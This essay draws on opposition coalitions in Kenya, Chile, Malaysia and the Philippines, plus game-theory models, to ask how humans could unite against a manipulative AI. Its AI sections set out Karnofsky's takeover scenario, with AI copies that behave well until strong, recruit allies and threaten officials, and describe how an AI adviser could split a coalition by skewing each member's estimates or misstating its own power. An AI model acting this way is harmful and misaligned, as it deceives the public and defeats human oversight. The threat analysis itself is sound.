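# Unifying leaders and legitimacy in human coalitions against a manipulative AI

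## Why might people resisting an AI need a leader they all accept?

A unifying leader is a person whom rival groups accept as the head of their common effort. Opposition parties have often looked for one when they faced a ruler none of them could beat alone. People in many countries might also need one if they had to resist an AI system that manipulated them through deception, pressure and favours. No such contest has taken place, so any account of it has to rely on political history and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Kenya is a useful case because much the same opposition ran against the same ruling party three times, twice divided and once together.

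### Three elections in Kenya

Daniel arap Moi had governed Kenya since 1978. He legalised opposition parties in December 1991, after foreign donors suspended new aid, and a year later he kept the presidency with well under two-fifths of the vote. Sources differ slightly on the share: Gandhi (2008), in *Coordination among Opposition Parties in Authoritarian Elections*, gives 36.6 per cent, while the Carter Center's *Observing the 2002 Kenya Elections* (2003) has 38. His three main rivals, Kenneth Matiba, Mwai Kibaki and Oginga Odinga, took about 63 per cent between them. In 1997 Moi won again, with 40 per cent against 14 other candidates. A term limit kept him off the ballot in 2002, and his chosen successor, Uhuru Kenyatta, got 31 per cent. Kibaki won with 62, at the head of a pact that joined 15 parties by the count of Ndegwa (2003), in *Kenya: Third Time Lucky?*

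Moi's government was what political scientists call an electoral authoritarian regime, one that holds real elections but tilts them heavily in its own favour. *Authoritarian leaders and multiparty elections in Africa* (Brown, 2001) reports that Moi picked the members of the electoral commission himself, that state radio and television favoured his party, and that before the 1992 vote militias drove an estimated 300,000 people from their homes, mostly members of ethnic groups that leaned towards the opposition. The usual response to such a regime is an opposition coalition, in which parties agree to campaign together or to back one candidate.

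It is unclear how much unity contributed to the Kenyan opposition's victory in 2002. Writing the year before, Brown gave reasons to doubt that a united opposition would have won in 1992. Matiba and Odinga, who had led two halves of a single movement, the Forum for the Restoration of Democracy (FORD), together took 43 per cent of the vote that year, enough on paper to beat Moi. But Brown argues that many of FORD's supporters among the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group, would have gone to Kibaki if it had run Odinga, and that many others would have left if it had run Matiba. He also thinks the ruling party would have rigged the election as much as it needed to. Other conditions had also changed by 2002. Moi was not standing, senior figures had left his party to join his opponents, and officials now counted the ballots at the polling stations, where cheating is harder.

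Brown's objection does imply, though, that joint candidates are worth little if the supporters of those who stood aside won't back them. This is why a unifying leader can appeal as a compromise, being few groups' first choice but someone nearly all can tolerate. In 1997 the parties came close to backing such a figure, Charity Ngilu, a political outsider from a small party, but the agreement fell apart. Kibaki, whom his strongest rival endorsed in 2002, was more prominent, having been runner-up in 1997.

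### Someone to converge on

A shared leader helps a coalition partly by being the obvious choice. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option people converge on because each expects the others to choose it.

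Why resistance needs one becomes clear from a small game in Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. He calls the two choices "friendly" and "aggressive". Relabelled for two groups that face a common opponent, the payoffs look like this, with group 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Group 2 resists | Group 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 resists** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
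| **Group 1 holds back** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both groups do best if both resist. But if each expects the other to hold back, each should hold back too, since that earns it 2 rather than 0. Game theorists call both resisting and both holding back Nash equilibria, meaning that neither group gains by changing course alone. If group 1 thinks group 2 will resist with probability *p*, resisting earns it 5*p* on average and holding back earns 2 + 2*p*, so it should resist only when *p* is above two-thirds.

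The more groups an effort needs, the more likely each one must be to take part. Suppose ten other groups must all resist for the effort to succeed, and each decides separately. For a two-thirds chance that all ten resist, each must be about 96 per cent likely to do so. With a leader whom everyone watches, the groups no longer decide separately. They all respond to the same call, and each knows that the others have heard it.

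The leader need not be wise for this to work. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson imagines strangers in a circle who must each write down one player's name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200; otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payoffs, but it gives everyone a reason to write that player's name. Myerson then changes the rules so that everyone earns $100 each time a player writes his own name. Under these rules, every player writes his own name, and the crown makes no difference.

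A focal point helps people who would follow a leader if they were sure that others would. It helps much less when each person wants to be the leader, which was close to the situation among Kenya's opposition leaders in 1992. According to Brown, each wanted the presidency for himself, even if the likely result was another win for the ruling party. Politicians, church leaders, the activist Wangari Maathai and the American ambassador all tried to unite them behind one person and failed.

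### Making the bargain believable

Rivals usually want something in return for standing aside. Gandhi simplifies the deal to two parties of similar strength. A's leader will run for president; B's will withdraw and receive an important ministry if A wins. B gets the smaller share, but a ministry is better than nothing, so the unequal split alone should not prevent a deal. But once in office, A may no longer need B. A strong president can dismiss ministers, dissolve the assembly or declare an emergency and ban B's party. B foresees this, so its leader runs too. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that its maker will later have reason to break.

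Gandhi tested the idea on presidential elections in dictatorships between 1946 and 2002, measuring coordination mainly by the leading challenger's vote share. She reads the results as support, but they are hard to square with her argument, which predicts a smaller share where the regime looks ready to yield and the presidency is strong. She treats a regime as ready to yield when someone has defected from the ruling elite to run against the incumbent. In those elections, the leading challenger's share was about six points larger for each step up in the president's power to dissolve the assembly. When she used the number of candidates as the measure instead, she found no effect. The case for the commitment problem therefore rests on its logic and on particular histories. Kenya's history fits well enough, since the president appointed the cabinet and Brown reports that no candidate would settle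 for a ministry that the winner could take back at any time.

Some of the parties to the 2002 pact apparently expected a constitutional reform after the election that would reduce the president's powers. Gandhi points out that this only postpones the problem, since the winner would have to carry out the reform against his own interest.

A shared leader can ease the problem if the groups can punish her. *Cooperating Through Leaders* (Levine, Modica and Rustichini, 2022) models two groups, each with its own leader, plus a "common leader" who cares about the average welfare of both. The game is harsher than the one above because each group does better by fighting, whatever the other does. For example, each group gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both fight. If only one fights, it gets 2 points and the other loses half a point. Each group follows the leader who promises it the most, and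 punishes that leader if it does worse than promised. With only the two group leaders, both groups fight.

Now suppose the common leader speaks last, and group 1's leader plans to fight while group 2 cooperates. If the common leader told group 2 to cooperate, she would get the average of 2 and minus a half, which is 0.75, less whatever penalty group 2 imposed for the broken promise. If that penalty is above 0.75, she prefers open fighting, which is worth 0 to her. She therefore won't tell group 2 to cooperate when group 1 plans to fight, so group 1's leader gains nothing from that plan, and both groups cooperate. With a weaker penalty, cooperation is never the equilibrium outcome. The model assumes that followers take promises at face value, which is optimistic even when nobody is trying to fool them.

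Myerson argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that a leader whom no third party can judge will be tempted to cheat past supporters, so he can recruit only limited support. He does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down. The leader most able to hold a coalition of rivals together is therefore one they can remove, but this also lets an outsider scheme to have him removed.

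### The right to lead

Coalitions also have to make decisions that some members dislike. For example, one government may have to switch off a profitable system while its neighbour gives up nothing. Threats and side payments can secure some compliance, but the supply of both is limited, and an opponent with more to offer can outbid the coalition. Legitimacy is the belief among followers that a leader has the right to lead, apart from fear or reward. When followers hold that belief, members who lose an argument still go along with the decision.

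People can hold that belief on several grounds, and it helps to keep them apart:

- **Consent:** the members chose the leader, or agreed to the way of choosing.
- **Fair procedure:** the leader decides by known rules and applies them to friends and rivals alike.
- **Good results:** following the leader has left people safer or better off.

Myerson retells a story from Herodotus that includes all three sources of legitimacy. Deioces, a Mede, became known for judging disputes fairly, and people from other villages began to bring him their cases. Then he refused to judge any longer. Robbery and lawlessness grew, and the Medes met to choose a king. They settled on Deioces because everyone was already talking about him. His legitimacy came first from fair procedure, then from results, which were visible mainly once he stopped judging, and finally from consent. Herodotus adds that Deioces had wanted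 power all along, and that his first requests as king were a palace and a bodyguard.

The grounds fail in different ways. Brown thinks Kibaki could not have led FORD in 1992 because its members would never have accepted a man who had only just left Moi's government. Competence could not have made up for that lack of consent. On procedure, Binmore (2001) warns in *Natural Justice and Political Stability* that when a leader ignores fairness, a breakaway group can form around fairness itself. Results may be the weakest ground in a contest with an AI, because an AI that runs part of the economy can make a leader's policies look like failures, or make a pliable leader look gifted.

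### How powerful an AI?

A manipulative AI here means one that pursues aims its makers did not intend and influences people by deception, pressure or favours. Whether a human leader could make any difference depends on what else the AI can do.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a sufficiently capable AI could defeat all of humanity combined, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument does not require an AI far cleverer than people. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so on his assumptions whoever built the first human-level system could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies coordinated against people, they could earn money, buy more hardware and develop weapons. The numbers are disputable, and he assumes the coordination for the sake of argument. But if an AI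 did become that powerful, the choice of a human spokesman would make very little difference.

If an AI's own operator can notice the trouble and switch the system off, nobody needs a coalition. A coalition matters when the operator can't do this but the AI still depends on people for *help* (renting servers or running a factory), *permission* (a licence, or access to a network) or *inaction* (not shutting it down). In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs at first need people, so they recruit human allies, hold property in human names and threaten politicians or company heads. People who can refuse together at this stage have bargaining power. If they refuse one at a time, the AI can go to the next country or company, much as Moi could withstand any one of his rivals.

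Nobody knows how long such a stage would last, or whether people would recognise it. In Karnofsky's account, the AIs mostly behave well until they are strong enough to win. A coalition might therefore have to form while there was still little evidence of danger, when its members would trust one another least.

### Where the comparison with autocrats is weak

The lessons from Kenya need discounting for several reasons.

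- **No election settles the contest.** Kenya's parties had a date to work towards, a count that both sides accepted in 2002 and an office that changed hands. Resistance to an AI might have no agreed finish, so a leader would have to hold the groups together for an unknown time, without a cabinet to share out at the end.
- **The coalition crosses borders.** Focal points depend on shared culture. Myerson notes that where a special staff marks the leader, a fancy crown on another player may count for nothing. Governments also have no common court with the standing to punish a leader who breaks a bargain, and the models above rely on punishment.
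- **The opponent may not split.** Defections from Moi's party strengthened his rivals in 2002. An AI's human allies might desert it, but copies of one system could have no faction to peel away.
- **The opponent may also advise the coalition's members.** Moi could reach inside the opposition, and in March 2002 his party absorbed one of its largest rivals, though that rival's leader was backing Kibaki by October. He did not draft his opponents' briefings or estimate for them what their partners would do. An AI in wide use might do both. In the two-group game above, an adviser that talked a group down from a 70 per cent to a 60 per cent chance that its partner would resist would turn its best choice from resisting to holding back, without one false word about the AI itself.

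## Do oppositions that unite win more often?

Oppositions that unite win more often than divided ones, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to uniting. The evidence below comes from elections, mostly in electoral authoritarian regimes, and from one mathematical model.

*Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding* (Feldman and McCoy, 2024) provides the simplest comparison. Of 448 elections for a president or prime minister between 2013 and mid-2023, it examines the 80 in which the opposition faced a leader or party that had been eroding democracy. Oppositions with a full coalition won 50 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those with no coalition and 13 per cent for those with a partial coalition, which drew in too few partners or left several alliances competing. These percentages don't account for other differences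 between the elections. Full coalitions were also uncommon, so a few different results would have changed their win rate considerably.

Other researchers have asked whether united oppositions make a country more democratic. In *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, Howard and Roessler (2006) looked for elections that weakened authoritarian rule, often by bringing in a much less authoritarian government. Gandhi puts their sample at 50 elections between 1990 and 2002, all in regimes where the ruler cheats but still faces a real contest. In a working-paper version, Howard and Roessler conclude that an opposition coalition explained these outcomes better than the structural and institutional factors scholars usually cited.

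Donno (2013), in *Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes*, covers the years 1990 to 2007 and separates competitive regimes from "hegemonic" ones, where the ruler is stronger. Among 177 elections, Donno counts 25 moves to electoral democracy, 18 in competitive regimes and seven in hegemonic ones. She argues that a weak ruler leads to such a move only if there is also pressure, either from an opposition coalition at home or from foreign governments that attach conditions to their favours.

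### What counts as uniting

These researchers define coalitions in different ways. Donno follows Howard and Roessler in coding only whether a coalition exists, so a loose pact and a tight one can get the same score. Feldman and McCoy require a significant share of the opposition to ally against the incumbent, and the partners must be unusual, such as parties with hostile programmes. In his doctoral dissertation, *Uniting Against Autocrats* (2012), Wahman counts a verbal promise to govern together after a win the same as running under one name with joint lists or agreed nominations. Coordination doesn't have to involve a shared presidential candidate, so the studies are better evidence about the value of coordinating than about the value of a unifying leader.

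Whether some recent oppositions count as united depends on the definition. Șar and Ayan Musil (2026), in *Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone*, point to Hungary, where a single party, Tisza, defeated Viktor Orbán's party in 2026, and to Turkey, where the Republican People's Party won local elections alone in 2024. Broad alliances had failed in both countries not long before. Șar and Ayan Musil credit the later victories to consolidation around one credible party, which they think was more accidental than planned. Under Feldman and McCoy's rules, neither opposition would count as a coalition. Wahman generally treats coordination within one party like coordination between several, so he might well count both as united. Two countries are limited evidence, but in both, voters gathered behind one party without a broad pact among party leaders.

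### Do parties unite because the ruler already looks weak?

Suppose a recession raises an opposition's chance of winning from 10 to 40 per cent. Its leaders see this and now have more reason to bargain over who would get which ministry, so they unite. Oppositions that unite in these conditions will win more often than oppositions elsewhere, even if uniting adds nothing to their chances.

Wahman (2012), in *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election*, finds that united oppositions won more often in 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries between 1973 and 2004, but that coalitions were also more likely where the opposition had a realistic chance of victory. The political scientist Nicolas van de Walle, whom Gandhi quotes, goes further and regards unity as a result of a growing probability of transition, not a cause. Kenya in 2002 partly fits his view, since Moi's party had already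 begun to split.

Wahman also disputes that coalitions make countries more democratic. The improvement was short-lived and came almost entirely from elections the opposition won. Part of it may come from how democracy is measured, because indexes tend to rise when an incumbent loses, whatever the winners do next. Howard and Roessler had used Kenya as an example of the good coalitions do, but Wahman treats it as a counterexample because the winning alliance broke up within three years and the next election brought irregularities and ethnic violence.

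Some evidence suggests that parties unite when the situation is bad for them. In Feldman and McCoy's data, oppositions formed full coalitions in a third of the elections where democracy had declined most, but in only about a tenth of those with mild decline. No opposition won in the severe cases, which came from just five countries. In the mild and moderate cases, oppositions with a broad coalition won about three times as often as those without one. If coalitions tend to form in harder contests, the raw comparison understates how much they help.

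Both patterns can hold, because a ruler who has captured the courts and the press may still be unpopular. They also come from different samples, and Feldman and McCoy's includes established democracies such as the United States in 2020. Together, the studies make it likely that unity helps against a beatable opponent, though nobody has established by how much, and that it helps little against one who already controls the outcome. If people facing an AI also unite only once victory looks realistic or the danger is obvious, they may be too late.

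### Leaders can agree without their supporters

In *Opposing Power*, a dissertation on Singapore and Malaysia, Ong (2018) argues that opposition parties face two problems in uniting. One is to avoid running candidates against each other. In South Korea's 1987 presidential election, the military regime's candidate, Roh Tae-woo, won with about 37 per cent of the vote because his opponents split the rest. Gandhi notes that the two leading opponents, Kim Dae-jung and Kim Young-sam, had 54 per cent between them. Party leaders can deal with this problem themselves by agreeing who will stand and where.

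The other problem is getting supporters to vote across party lines, since a party that withdraws its candidate can't make its voters back an ally's. The parties therefore campaign jointly to show that they are united and that none of them is extreme. Ong argues that the need for this depends on how different the parties look. In Singapore, where voters see the opposition parties as much alike, the parties bargain over who contests which seat but make only feeble attempts at a common campaign. Malaysia's opposition parties are far apart, and each has too narrow a base to win a mixed district alone, so they have had reason both to bargain over seats and to campaign together.

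A survey experiment in Malaysia suggests that such support can depend on who would govern. Gandhi and Ong, in *Committed or Conditional Democrats*, found that voters strongly backed opposition candidates before they knew which party would lead the resulting government. Support fell significantly when they expected the party they liked least to govern. The experiment measured survey answers rather than votes, but the result fits Brown's doubts about FORD's supporters in Kenya.

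A compromise figure has an advantage because few voters will see her as the agent of the party they fear, though they may still ask who is backing her. In a coalition of countries, people might similarly worry that a rival government will dominate. An AI could try to weaken such a coalition, without disputing the case for resistance, by telling each country's public that the partner it likes least is really in charge.

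### The cost of nearly winning

Uniting can also leave an opposition worse off if it narrowly loses. Samet (2024), in *When you come at the king*, calls this a "nearly stunning election", in which the ruler is frightened but still has the means to act on that fear. According to *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary of the research from Stanford University's CDDRL, Samet studied 286 elections between 1990 and 2022 in which the same leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. Oppositions formed coalitions in 58 of them, and the ruler lost only 28.

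The median coalition won 36 per cent of the vote, against 13 per cent for individual opposition parties. Some of that gap comes from adding votes together, since two parties with 18 per cent each would form a coalition with 36 per cent without gaining any voters. In elections that the ruler survived, moderately strong opposition results were followed by some improvement in democracy, but as the opposition's share approached 50 per cent, democracy declined sharply, and the damage lasted into at least the medium term. The link with repression and electoral fraud in particular was weaker. CDDRL suggests that rulers have other tools, such as keeping the opposition off state media.

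In Cambodia, the strongest opposition party won 22 per cent of the vote in 2008. The two largest opposition parties then joined forces and took about 45 per cent in 2013. They alleged fraud and refused their seats, and the state responded violently when their supporters protested. The prime minister, Hun Sen, at first made concessions, including reforming the election commission. But by 2015 his bodyguards were beating opposition lawmakers in public, and he had withdrawn his pardon of Sam Rainsy, one of the opposition's leaders. After the opposition did well in local elections in 2017, the government arrested some of its leaders, drove others into exile and dissolved the party. Hun Sen's party faced no serious opposition in the 2018 election.

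It is less clear that the coalition itself provoked this. Hun Sen took his harshest measures four years after the close result, when a survey for his government had found the opposition more popular than before. A single party with the same support might have frightened him just as much. Samet concludes only that oppositions should take the risk seriously, not that they should stay divided. A coalition that tried to shut down an AI and failed might face a similar risk, since the attempt would reveal who had joined and how close they had come to succeeding.

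### When does it pay to be one movement?

The Cambodian merger created a stronger challenger, and also one that the government could remove by banning a single party. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, have a mathematical model that includes a similar trade-off. Their subject is job loss. One movement wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers, and its opponent, which includes the AI industry, wants to deploy AI without such limits. Three numbers describe the conflict:

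- ***m*** is the number of parts in the movement, so *m* = 1 means complete unity.
- ***n*** is the number of parts in its opponent.
- ***s*** is the opponent's total strength divided by the movement's.

The sides fight a series of battles, each between one part of the movement and one part of the opponent. If the movement's total strength is *F*, each of its parts has *F*/*m*, and each part of the opponent has *sF*/*n*. The odds of winning a battle equal the ratio of these strengths, *n*/(*sm*). The movement wins the whole conflict once it is *n* battles ahead, and loses once it is *m* battles behind. Probability theorists know this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet repeatedly until one has no money left. Writing *x* for *sm*/*n*, the movement's chance of overall victory is

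*q* = (1 − *x*ᵐ) / (1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ),

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) in the special case where *x* is exactly 1.

If the opponent has ten parts and four times the movement's strength, a united movement has *x* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6/(1 − 0.4¹¹), or about 0.60. If the movement splits in two, *x* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.36/(1 − 0.8¹²), or about 0.39. The table gives these results and some others from the same formula.

| Opponent | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 3 |
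|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parts, *s* = 4 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Ten parts, *s* = 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| One part, *s* = 4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| One part, *s* = 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Against the weaker opponent with ten parts, a movement in two parts does slightly better than a united one. It wins only 71 per cent of its battles, compared with 83 per cent for the united movement, but it can lose once and carry on, whereas a single defeat finishes the united movement. As the opponent gets stronger, being able to survive a defeat matters less than having more force in each battle. Against ten parts, complete unity becomes the better choice once *s* passes about 2.5. Park and Tegmark prove more generally that, for any large enough *s*, the movement's chance of winning is highest at *m* = 1 and falls towards zero as the number of parts grows.

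The bottom two rows may be closer to a contest with a single, undivided AI. Unity is better than a split in both, and under the formula it beats a two-way split whenever *s* is above one-half. But the movement's chances are much lower in these rows. In this model, a divided opponent helps the movement more than its own unity does.

Park and Tegmark then ask whether members would choose to unite. Each must give something up to do so, and any member can veto the plan. A member gains from agreeing only if the increase in *q*, multiplied by the value of victory to that member, exceeds the value of what they give up. In the example with *s* = 4, going from two parts to one raises *q* by about 0.21, so victory must be worth at least 4.7 times what the member gives up. Members who care little about the future, or who underestimate the harm they face, will put too low a value on victory. Those who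 expect to benefit from the opponent's victory will refuse however little they would have to give up.

Members may refuse to unite if they overestimate or underestimate the opponent's strength. Those who think *s* is 20 will put a united movement's chance of winning at about one in 2,000, and will refuse unless they value victory at some 2,000 times what they would lose by uniting. Those who think *s* is 2 will believe that uniting slightly lowers the chance of winning. A manipulative AI could therefore try to keep people apart by exaggerating its power to some of them and understating it to others.

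That last step goes beyond the model, which doesn't include deception. Members can be wrong about *s*, but the opponent can't cause the error. Park and Tegmark do quote statements by AI executives and researchers that could encourage such errors if taken at face value, but they note that the statements don't prove an intent to divide anyone. The model doesn't include a leader either. The parts merge by unanimous vote, and the merged movement keeps all of its strength, *F*. Gandhi and Ong's result is a reason to doubt that assumption, since some supporters may leave when they learn who will be in charge.

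## How did Aylwin, Kibaki and Mahathir become shared candidates?

A real opposition has to settle on a leader, unlike the movement in Park and Tegmark's model. Patricio Aylwin in Chile, Mwai Kibaki in Kenya and Mahathir Mohamad in Malaysia all led broad coalitions to victory, although some of each man's new allies held his past against him. The evidence on how they managed it comes from party documents, news reports and later studies. Much of the bargaining was private, so parts of the story depend on what the participants chose to tell.

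### Chile, 1989

General Augusto Pinochet seized power in 1973 by overthrowing Salvador Allende's elected left-wing government. Aylwin belonged to the Christian Democrats, a centrist party. El Temps (1989), a Catalan-language magazine, wrote that he and most of his colleagues had left the way open to the coup. Pinochet then outlawed the Socialists and Communists, whose support Aylwin would later want.

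Chile's opposition first united for a vote in which it didn't need a candidate. On 5 October 1988, Chileans voted on whether Pinochet should have another eight years in office. A coalition of 17 parties, later known as the Concertación, campaigned for "No" and won. Aylwin was its spokesman, and Wikipedia's *1989 Chilean general election* lists his prominence in the media among the reasons he became its presidential candidate the next year.

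Aylwin had to win over his own party first. Eduardo Frei Ruiz-Tagle, a former president's son, and Gabriel Valdés also wanted the candidacy, and the contest brought accusations and the theft of internal voting records. Andrés Zaldívar's name came up as a consensus choice. Ensignia writes in *Chile 1989* that the fight greatly damaged the image of the party and of the whole opposition. The contest ended in early February 1989, when the party's national council chose Aylwin.

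The Christian Democrats then had to decide how broad a coalition they wanted. Ensignia reports one politician's view that a small coalition without awkward partners would have given the party more seats and sole control of the government, while a broad one would be better able to govern after Pinochet. In March the party chose the broad coalition, calling for a government that included the other parties and for electoral pacts that would represent them fairly.

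Those parties still had their own hopefuls. The Radicals put forward their leader, Enrique Silva Cimma, and part of the left backed Ricardo Lagos, who had become famous by confronting Pinochet on television. Alejandro Hales, an independent, was also a contender. Silva Cimma withdrew on 10 June, and Lagos's parties endorsed Aylwin on 23 June. The coalition nominated him on 6 July. Hales's speech at the campaign's opening rally ten days later, *Discurso de Alejandro Hales*, praised the parties for putting a common victory above their own legitimate ambitions.

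The left did not give its support unconditionally. The Partido Socialista de Chile's *Declaracion Publica*, dated 22 June 1989, bases the party's support on four points that it describes as already agreed:

- justice for victims of human-rights abuses, with punishment for the culprits and reparations;
- democratic reform of the institutions inherited from the dictatorship;
- an economic policy that favoured the poor;
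- an end to the banning of parties and ideas.

These were promises about policy rather than jobs. Silva Cimma later became foreign minister and Lagos education minister, but it is unclear whether anyone had offered them those posts beforehand.

Aylwin won in December with 55 per cent of the vote. Hernán Büchi, Pinochet's former finance minister, got 29 per cent, and an independent businessman took the other 15. The Concertación also won 69 of the 120 seats in the lower house. The right had helped Aylwin by quarrelling over its own candidate. Büchi had turned down the role in May and accepted it only in July.

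### Kenya, 2002

Kibaki was Daniel arap Moi's vice-president for ten years until Moi dismissed him in 1988. The Mail & Guardian's *Kenyan opposition unites behind single candidate* (2002) reports that he had resisted the introduction of multiparty democracy. He joined the opposition once opposition parties were legal and lost two presidential elections. By 2002, activists mocked him as a reluctant reformer and rivals called him an ethnic chauvinist, according to Arriola's *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa*.

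*Grand coalition* (Nyarangi, 2026), a retrospective in a Kenyan newspaper, describes about a year of mostly secret talks. Opposition members of parliament met civil society groups in January. In May, Kibaki held a summit with two other party leaders, Kijana Wamalwa and Charity Ngilu. His side wanted each party to keep its own identity and back a joint candidate, but the other two leaders outvoted him in favour of a single umbrella party. Their alliance later chose Kibaki as its candidate, over the objections of a group that wanted someone neutral from civil society.

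Meanwhile, Moi's party was splitting over his choice of Uhuru Kenyatta as successor. Raila Odinga, whose father Oginga had run in 1992, left the party along with the vice-president, George Saitoti, and several ministers. Many of Odinga's followers thought he had earned the opposition's nomination by leading the revolt. Saitoti thought his years as vice-president entitled him to it. Kalonzo Musyoka, another defector, and Simeon Nyachae, a former minister who had left earlier, wanted it too.

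Through September they met at the Nairobi Club and at the home of Moody Awori, whom all sides respected for his age. At one meeting, Kibaki promised to serve only one term if they picked him. Odinga liked the idea. Nyachae insisted on a ballot, and they agreed to hold a rally in Uhuru Park to find out what the public wanted.

At the rally Odinga announced "Kibaki tosha", Swahili for "Kibaki is enough", and the crowd applauded. Nyachae was furious, and said the next day that he would run alone. It later emerged that Odinga had already settled on Kibaki with Kibaki's team at a hotel before the rally. The evening before the rally, the negotiators had left Kibaki and Saitoti in a room at Awori's house and told them to stay there until one gave way. The rally was therefore mostly the announcement of a private deal, though it looked like a consultation, and the announcement worked much like the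 crown in Myerson's game.

Kibaki won in December with nearly twice Kenyatta's vote, and Nyachae came third. The partnership broke down once he was in office.

### Malaysia, 2018

Mahathir had been prime minister for 22 years, until 2003, and had led the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), which had dominated every government since independence. In the financial crisis of the late 1990s he fell out with his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, who was then imprisoned until 2004. *Opposition in transition* (2019), a comparison of seven Malaysian elections, attributes the quarrel to disagreements over policy and presumably over the party leadership. Anwar's arrest set off a protest movement, Reformasi, from which much of the later opposition grew. Mahathir helped to break up the movement's first coalition by goading its Islamist member into publishing plans for an Islamic state that a secular partner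 could not accept.

By 2015 Anwar was back in prison, this time under Prime Minister Najib Razak, and the Islamists had left the opposition alliance. The remaining parties formed a new coalition, Pakatan Harapan, which most observers thought had too little support among rural Malays.

The reconciliation began around the time of a family grievance, which may have prompted it. In February 2016 Mahathir's son lost his post as chief minister of the state of Kedah, and Mahathir left UMNO the same month. He and opposition politicians signed a declaration calling for Najib to resign. He also met Anwar at a court hearing that year, in front of the press. In September he founded a party, Bersatu, which became a full member of Pakatan Harapan in March 2017. He became the coalition's chairman that July.

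In January 2018 the coalition named Mahathir its candidate for prime minister and Anwar his successor. Anwar was to take over some time after his release from prison, but the handover did not happen as planned. *Opposition in transition* describes this pact as decisive in persuading Reformasi veterans to accept Mahathir, whom they had once marched against, because it made him only an interim leader.

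In May, Pakatan Harapan won 113 of the 222 seats, one more than it needed for a majority. Bersatu won only 13 of those 113. Parties can more easily accept a prime minister from such a small party where they can share out seats. As Gandhi points out, parties can divide up constituencies before a legislative election, but only one person can hold a presidency.

### Aquino and Laurel in the Philippines

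Ferdinand Marcos, president of the Philippines since 1965, announced a snap election in an American television interview in November 1985. Salvador Laurel's party, the United Nationalist Democratic Organization (UNIDO), had already nominated him for president in June. Corazon Aquino, whose husband, the opposition leader Benigno Aquino, was assassinated in 1983, had never held office. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), she refused for more than a month to declare her candidacy, and Laurel's campaign gained ground until a meeting of the opposition's National Unification Committee interrupted it.

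By early December Laurel was willing to run for vice-president, but he and Aquino could not agree on a party label. Aquino wanted a new grouping of her own, and Laurel insisted on UNIDO. The label mattered because the largest opposition party was entitled to official poll watchers in every precinct, a safeguard against fraud. The Christian Science Monitor's *Marcos opposition fails to unite* describes the pressure on Laurel to give way. Businessmen reportedly warned him that they would never back him if he split the vote, the Catholic Church favoured Aquino, and her supporters hinted that she would probably be only a transitional president. The talks still collapsed on Sunday 8 December.

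They reached a deal three days later, a little over an hour before nominations closed. Aquino agreed to run under UNIDO's banner, and Laurel accepted second place on the ticket. The main mediator told The Christian Science Monitor that neither could have won alone and that funds would have dried up for both (*Opposition unites at 11th hour to challenge Marcos*). Laurel reportedly wanted to be prime minister and asked for about 30 per cent of the ministries.

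The parliament, which Marcos's supporters dominated, declared him the winner in February 1986. He fled after civilians and soldiers rose up against him. Aquino made Laurel prime minister and quickly abolished the post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Laurel Criticizes Aquino, Plans Opposition Drive*.

### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for these choices. The table shows roughly how well each one fits.

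| Explanation | Aylwin | Kibaki | Mahathir | Aquino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the old regime reassured its supporters | Weakly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Age or a short term made the leader less threatening | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Short term only |
| The leader was already known | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money bought endorsements | No sign | Yes, according to Arriola | No sign | Donors pressed for unity |

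Mahathir is the best example of a former insider who could reassure a regime's supporters. Many Malaysians saw him as the father of the country's economic growth, and *Opposition in transition* argues that the government did not dare to jail him. It also credits him and Bersatu with eroding UMNO's support among Malays. Even so, only 25 to 30 per cent of Malays voted for his coalition, against 35 to 40 per cent for the government's.

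Kibaki's allies seem to have wanted to play down his connection to Moi. *Kenya*, a Voice of America report from October 2002, quotes Awori's speech at the conference that nominated Kibaki. Awori praised Kibaki's record as finance minister under Jomo Kenyatta, Moi's predecessor, but said only that circumstances had been difficult during his years as Moi's deputy. The defectors from Moi's party may have found a former colleague easier to accept, but they had left because of Uhuru Kenyatta, and several of them wanted the nomination for themselves. Brown thought Kibaki's ties to Moi were a handicap in 1992, and his ten years in opposition probably helped his candidacy more than the ten years in government.

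Aylwin had never served under Pinochet, so he could offer the regime's supporters moderation but no shared past. Nueva Revista's *Chile el final de la excepcion* (1990) reports that he wanted a dialogue with the armed forces, which had accepted his victory without enthusiasm. His stance in 1973 may have made him less alarming to the right, but it was a liability with the left, and the Socialists' first condition was justice for the dictatorship's victims. The explanation fails completely in the Philippines. Aquino's people distrusted Laurel partly because he had belonged to Marcos's camp until 1980 and had former Marcos supporters among his advisers. Aquino, who had no tie to the regime, got the nomination.

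The nearest equivalent in a coalition against an AI might be someone who had run an AI company. They could reassure people who depend on AI systems, but would have to overcome the suspicion of those who blame the companies for the danger.

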